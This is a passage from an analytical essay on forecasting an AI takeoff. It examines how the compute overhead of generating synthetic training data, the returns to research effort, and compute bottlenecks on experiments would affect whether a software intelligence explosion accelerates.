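The delay happens once. If it comes before AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, takeoff starts later but lasts just as long, because the developer still has to cross a 10,000-fold gap and does so at the same speed. The forecaster can therefore keep the single-input model and only has to divide the starting level of effective compute by 1 + r.

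### An overhead that rises

Under the square-root rule, ten times the training compute needs 3.2 times as much data. As the developer needs more data, the generator might also have to write more tokens for each useful one, because the developer uses the best source documents and the easiest problems first. Suppose the generator grows in step with the student, so that the compute to write a token stays a fixed fraction of the compute to train on one. If the number of tokens written per useful token rises in proportion to the amount of data, the overhead rises in proportion to the square root of training compute. An overhead of 1 would reach 10 after a hundredfold rise in training compute, and 100 after a 10,000-fold rise.

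Once the overhead r is large, nearly all of T goes to generation, so T is roughly C × r, where C is training compute. Since r grows as C^(1/2), T grows as C^(3/2), and C therefore grows as T^(2/3). If T grows fourfold a year, training compute grows only about 2.5-fold.

With compute growth alone, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take about 10 years instead of 6.6. A smaller starting overhead shortens this slightly, to 9.5 years if it starts at 1 and 8.3 years if it starts at 0.1. Better algorithms shrink the difference. If A triples every year and has no effect on the overhead, the crossing takes 4.6 years instead of 3.7.

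The square root is only one possible slope. If the overhead grows as C to the power b, the crossing by compute alone takes 6.6 × (1 + b) years:

| Assumption about the overhead | b | Years to cross the gap by compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 6.6 |
| Doubles with each tenfold rise in training compute | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Rises as the square root of training compute | 0.5 | 10 |
| Rises as fast as in the megadocs experiments | 1.25 | 15 |
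| Follows Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning | 2 | 20 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the measurements in earlier sections. In the megadocs experiments, going from 2 rewrites per document to 32 raised the gain in real tokens 2.2-fold, while the generated tokens needed per real token gained rose from 4 to 29, or roughly as the 2.5 power of the gain. Data needs grow as the square root of compute, so b is about 1.25 for a generator that grows in step with the student. With a generator of fixed size, b would be about 0.75 and the crossing would take about 12 years. Ord estimated that matching a tenfold increase in pretraining takes about 1,000 times more reinforcement learning. The range around that estimate, from 200 to 10,000 times, would give 15 to 27 years.

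Neither slope is likely to hold over four orders of magnitude. A developer would look for new documents, new tasks and better methods long before reaching that scale, and Khatri and colleagues showed that changing the method can raise the ceiling on reinforcement learning.

In this case compute is still the only input, but each additional unit produces less. A forecaster could miss this in historical data, because an overhead that rises from 0.01 to 0.1 barely changes the total.

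### Data that compute can't supply

If a fixed share of the training data has to come from the real world, such as recordings of people doing their jobs, the amount of real data needed still grows as the square root of training compute. Training compute can then usefully grow only as fast as the square of the supply of real data.

If that supply grows by 20% a year, useful training compute grows 1.44-fold a year. Crossing the gap by compute alone then takes about 25 years, however many chips the developer buys. If the supply grows by 50% a year, it takes about 11 years. The supply has to double every year to keep pace with compute that grows fourfold a year.

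The forecast in *A Stargate for Data* implies that spending on outside data will nearly double each year until 2030. Real data would then almost keep up with compute, if the extra money buys proportionally more data rather than just raising its price.

The required share might also fall. If better learning methods halved it every year while the supply grew by 20%, useful training compute could grow 5.8-fold a year, which is faster than the chips allow. This is roughly what Forethought expects late in a software intelligence explosion. Reed's view corresponds to a share that hardly falls.

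A model with effective compute as its only input fails here, because two developers with the same effective compute could have AI models with very different abilities. A forecast then needs a second variable with its own growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats data as a separate input to AI capabilities, and the revenue from better AI pays for more data. It also separates the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A lack of data could hold back the broad capabilities while the narrow ones accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence for calibrating the data input, because AI companies publish very few figures on their data spending.

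### Where the measurements fall

Rewriting web text fits the constant case best, as long as the developer has new documents to rewrite. Small rephrasers did nearly as well as large ones, so the overhead can fall as the student models grow, as it did in SynPro, from 0.36 to 0.24. Self-play in Go also fits, because AlphaGo Zero's overhead was enormous but stayed within the same range as the program improved.

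A rising overhead has more support than a constant one once the developer runs short of new documents or moves to hard problems. Each further rewrite of the same page adds less, and each correct solution to a harder problem takes more attempts. The shrinking gains in Strozzi's and Schröder's repeated rounds also suggest that overhead rises, but those experiments were too small to show how steeply.

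There are arguments about data that can't be generated at all, but hardly any measurements, and nobody has published a count of how much real experience an AI needs in a new job.

Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data would double the compute for a training run, but the estimate covers only one step from generator to student, so it doesn't show whether the overhead stays constant or rises. A real training run also mixes several kinds of data. Even if the overhead is constant for most of them, the kind whose overhead rises fastest would eventually use most of the generation compute, unless the developer left it out.

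### Generation on a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, compute (T) hardly grows. A developer that loses half of its training compute to generation can't wait six months for new chips to replace it, so it has to make up the loss through better software.

Turning a data shortage into a need for compute therefore helps much less here than in an ordinary takeoff, because compute is the scarce input. Chips that are generating data can't also run experiments or AI researchers. Competition for chips is already growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

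A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. OpenAI's final training runs took about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024. If a developer kept that share, and generated data for those runs with an overhead of r, training and data together would take 10% × (1 + r):

- An overhead of 1 would leave 80% of the compute for experiments and AI researchers.
- An overhead of 2 would leave 70%.
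- An overhead of 5 would leave 40%.
- An overhead of 9 would leave nothing.

The developer could also train smaller models. Forethought thinks a very fast software intelligence explosion would probably require this anyway, since long training runs would slow down each cycle of improvement.

Better software reduces the compute needed for generation as well as training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of better chips. The compute needed to generate data of a fixed quality should fall at a similar rate. But the developer wants data of rising quality, so the overhead falls only if the extra compute for better data grows more slowly than the software improves.

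Forethought points out that a company can run many experiments on the same dataset, so more experiments don't require more data. The exception is reinforcement learning, where experiments need fresh attempts.

The need for more data is also weaker than in an ordinary takeoff. Software progress lets developers reach the same capabilities with less compute and less data, so a software intelligence explosion doesn't rely on ever-larger training sets. Forethought adds that the data couldn't grow by orders of magnitude anyway while training compute stays fixed. It does expect a large one-time gain from reinforcement learning, where a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a score. Scoring the steps in between would extract much more data from each task. Most of the extra compute would therefore go to better data, and it's unclear how much that would take.

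Generated data can also affect a forecast in two ways, by raising A and by using up part of T. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* lists better synthetic data and training environments among the software advances that could drive an intelligence explosion on existing hardware. A forecaster who extrapolates the past growth of A includes their benefit, but may leave out the compute used to produce them if developers didn't count it in their training totals.

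### The condition for acceleration

On a fixed stock of chips, better software lets a developer get more work out of its AI researchers, and that work improves the software further, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists measure the balance between these two effects by the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forecasters usually write the returns as r, but r already stands for the overhead here, so this section uses n.

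Doubling software efficiency again takes 2^(1/n) times as much cumulative research as before. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/n) ÷ 2

Progress accelerates if n is above 1 and slows if n is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before when n is 1.2, and 19% more when n is 0.8.

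Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models, the last from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The estimates' uncertainty ranges are wide, and nearly all include 1.

Tadepalli also argues that a takeoff model needs two measures of returns. AI can speed up research by using less compute for tasks it already does (efficiency) or by taking over new ones (capability). With efficiency gains alone, the remaining human tasks eventually become the bottleneck, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without adding AI labour. So the returns to both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's baseline is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the weaker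 of the two in 80% of simulations. This matters for generated data because generating it uses the same inference compute that runs the AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar threshold by a different method. They put the returns to research at about 1, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since early 2025, and they think the figure is rising. If generating data took more compute, the threshold would be higher. If this cut the returns from 1 to 0.8, for example, each point would have to make research about 19% more productive.

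Two months later there was stronger evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold at which overall progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) read METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and judged, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had already crossed it. A week later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted superintelligence by 2030 because automated research would compress so much progress into a single year. But Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so its acceleration is weak evidence about what happens when the number of chips stops growing and data generation has to take chips from other uses.

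### A handicap equal at every step

Forethought's main argument is that having to construct better data than people can supply would slow a software intelligence explosion without ending the acceleration.

In an example from Forethought, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman if there were no data problem, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half. The second step is still four times as fast as the first, because neither can draw on superhuman data written by people, and this makes both harder by about the same amount.

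Tadepalli's model supports this. In it, the conditions for an explosion don't depend on how many chips the developer has, so permanently reserving a fixed share of them for generating data changes the speed of progress but neither of the returns. When the number of chips is fixed, an equal handicap corresponds to a constant overhead.

Forethought describes how the slowdown could reverse. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the level of the best experts, past trends already include some of that difficulty. Passing that level would remove the difficulty, and progress would accelerate more than the trends imply. Forethought thinks a sudden change is more likely, because copying experts is so different from creating data from scratch. It also thinks data problems are unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice as long.

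A more serious problem for the argument is that better data may have supplied much of the past returns. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* finds that newer data accounts for about two thirds of the gain on a log scale. Most of that came from better selection of web pages, and a developer can't get the same gain twice from the same pages. If gains from data stopped and nothing replaced them, returns of 1.89 would fall to about 0.65, well below the threshold. That assumption is extreme, because developers are finding other ways to improve data, but losing a source of progress lowers n itself, which a constant handicap doesn't do.

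### A handicap that grows

Forethought's example can also show how much a growing handicap would matter. The first step still takes six months. The second would take one month without a data problem, so if the handicap had grown from 1.5-fold to sixfold by then, the second step would also take six months and there would be no acceleration. The handicap has to quadruple between the steps for this to happen, but the example assumes very fast acceleration, and the published estimates of n leave much less room for the handicap to grow.

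In the small model, progress keeps accelerating only while the handicap grows by less than a factor of 2^(1 − 1/n) with each doubling of software efficiency:

| Returns to research effort (n) | Basis of the estimate | Most the handicap can grow per doubling of software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | No acceleration even without a handicap |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency | 5% |
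| 1.2 | Computer vision | 12% |
| 1.26 | Computer vision, from Ho and Whitfill | 15% |
| 1.89 | Language models, from Ho and Whitfill | 39% |

The overhead itself can grow faster than this while it is small. If final runs take 10% of research compute, raising the overhead from 0.1 to 0.2 slows the remaining research by only about 1%. Raising it from 1 to 2 slows that research by 14%, enough to end the acceleration when n is 1.2. Raising it from 2 to 4 slows it by 40%, which would end the acceleration even when n is 1.89.

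How fast the overhead would rise is unknown. As an illustration, the second row of the earlier table of slopes has the overhead doubling with each tenfold gain in software efficiency, or rising about 23% with each doubling of efficiency. If the overhead starts at 1 and n is 1.2, the overhead would reach about 3 after roughly five doublings, when the software would be more than 30 times as efficient as at the start. Acceleration would end there. Progress would therefore speed up for a while and then slow, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

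A real developer would do better than this, because it could cut back on generation when it took too much compute and accept somewhat worse data. It might also find a way to generate data with less compute. So the equal-handicap argument holds when the overhead is constant, small, or rising very slowly. When n is close to 1, even a modest rise makes the argument fail.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

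These calculations all assume that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. But research also needs experiments, which run on the same chips. If the number of AI researchers grows and the number of experiments doesn't, the effect on research depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. As an illustration, suppose that thinking and experiments start with equal weight and the compute for experiments stays fixed:

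| σ | Basis | Research speed with 10 times the AI labour | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting raw compute | 4.6× | No limit |
| 1 | Middle case | 3.2× | No limit |
| 0.7 | Manufacturing plants | 2.4× | About 5× |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting frontier-scale experiments | 1× | 1× |

Forethought's rough forecast resembles the middle case. Forethought guesses that when AI alone could do as much research as the human staff alone, the two together would supply about ten times the human labour, and software progress would run about three times as fast.

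The top and bottom rows both come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu collected estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that compute can replace staff.

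But training runs also grew, so an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive. The companies spent a growing share on such experiments even as their price rose, which suggests that the companies couldn't do without them. Accounting for the size of training runs moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The data are too weak to settle which is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed over time, the frontier-scale estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the returns to research fell about threefold, to below 1, when they allowed for compute bottlenecks.

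The 0.7 figure comes from how factories trade off machines against workers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses it as evidence for the objection but concludes that there is a good chance compute bottlenecks won't slow the explosion. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* notes that most participants in the debate think the two inputs are complements and disagree mainly about how strongly.

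If research labor and compute are complements, a software intelligence explosion is hard to get. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 and a fixed compute budget for experiments, progress accelerates without limit only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. Better software might get around this by letting each experiment use less compute, so that both inputs grow on the same chips. This works if small experiments are informative. If experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest training runs, better software enlarges both, and the number of experiments stays the same.

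Some discoveries seem to need scale. *Forethought's Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre (2026)*, a podcast episode, discusses breakthroughs such as the Transformer that help only in large models, which AI researchers with small experiment budgets could miss. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve n and bring every estimate in the table of returns below 1.

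It classes this as a compute bottleneck and says that it would arise whatever the state of the data. That is true, but generated data makes it worse, because every chip that generates data is unavailable for a large experiment. AI researchers and experiments both run on chips, so a developer that gives up 10% of its research compute can shrink each by 10% and immediately lose about 10% of its research effort, whatever the value of σ. The value of σ determines whether better software can recover that effort.

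AI companies could measure this directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A company could add a group of teams whose extra chips may only generate training data. If those teams progressed as fast as teams with the same number of extra chips for experiments, generating data would be as useful as the experiments it displaces. Companies could repeat the trial with successive models to see whether the overhead was rising.
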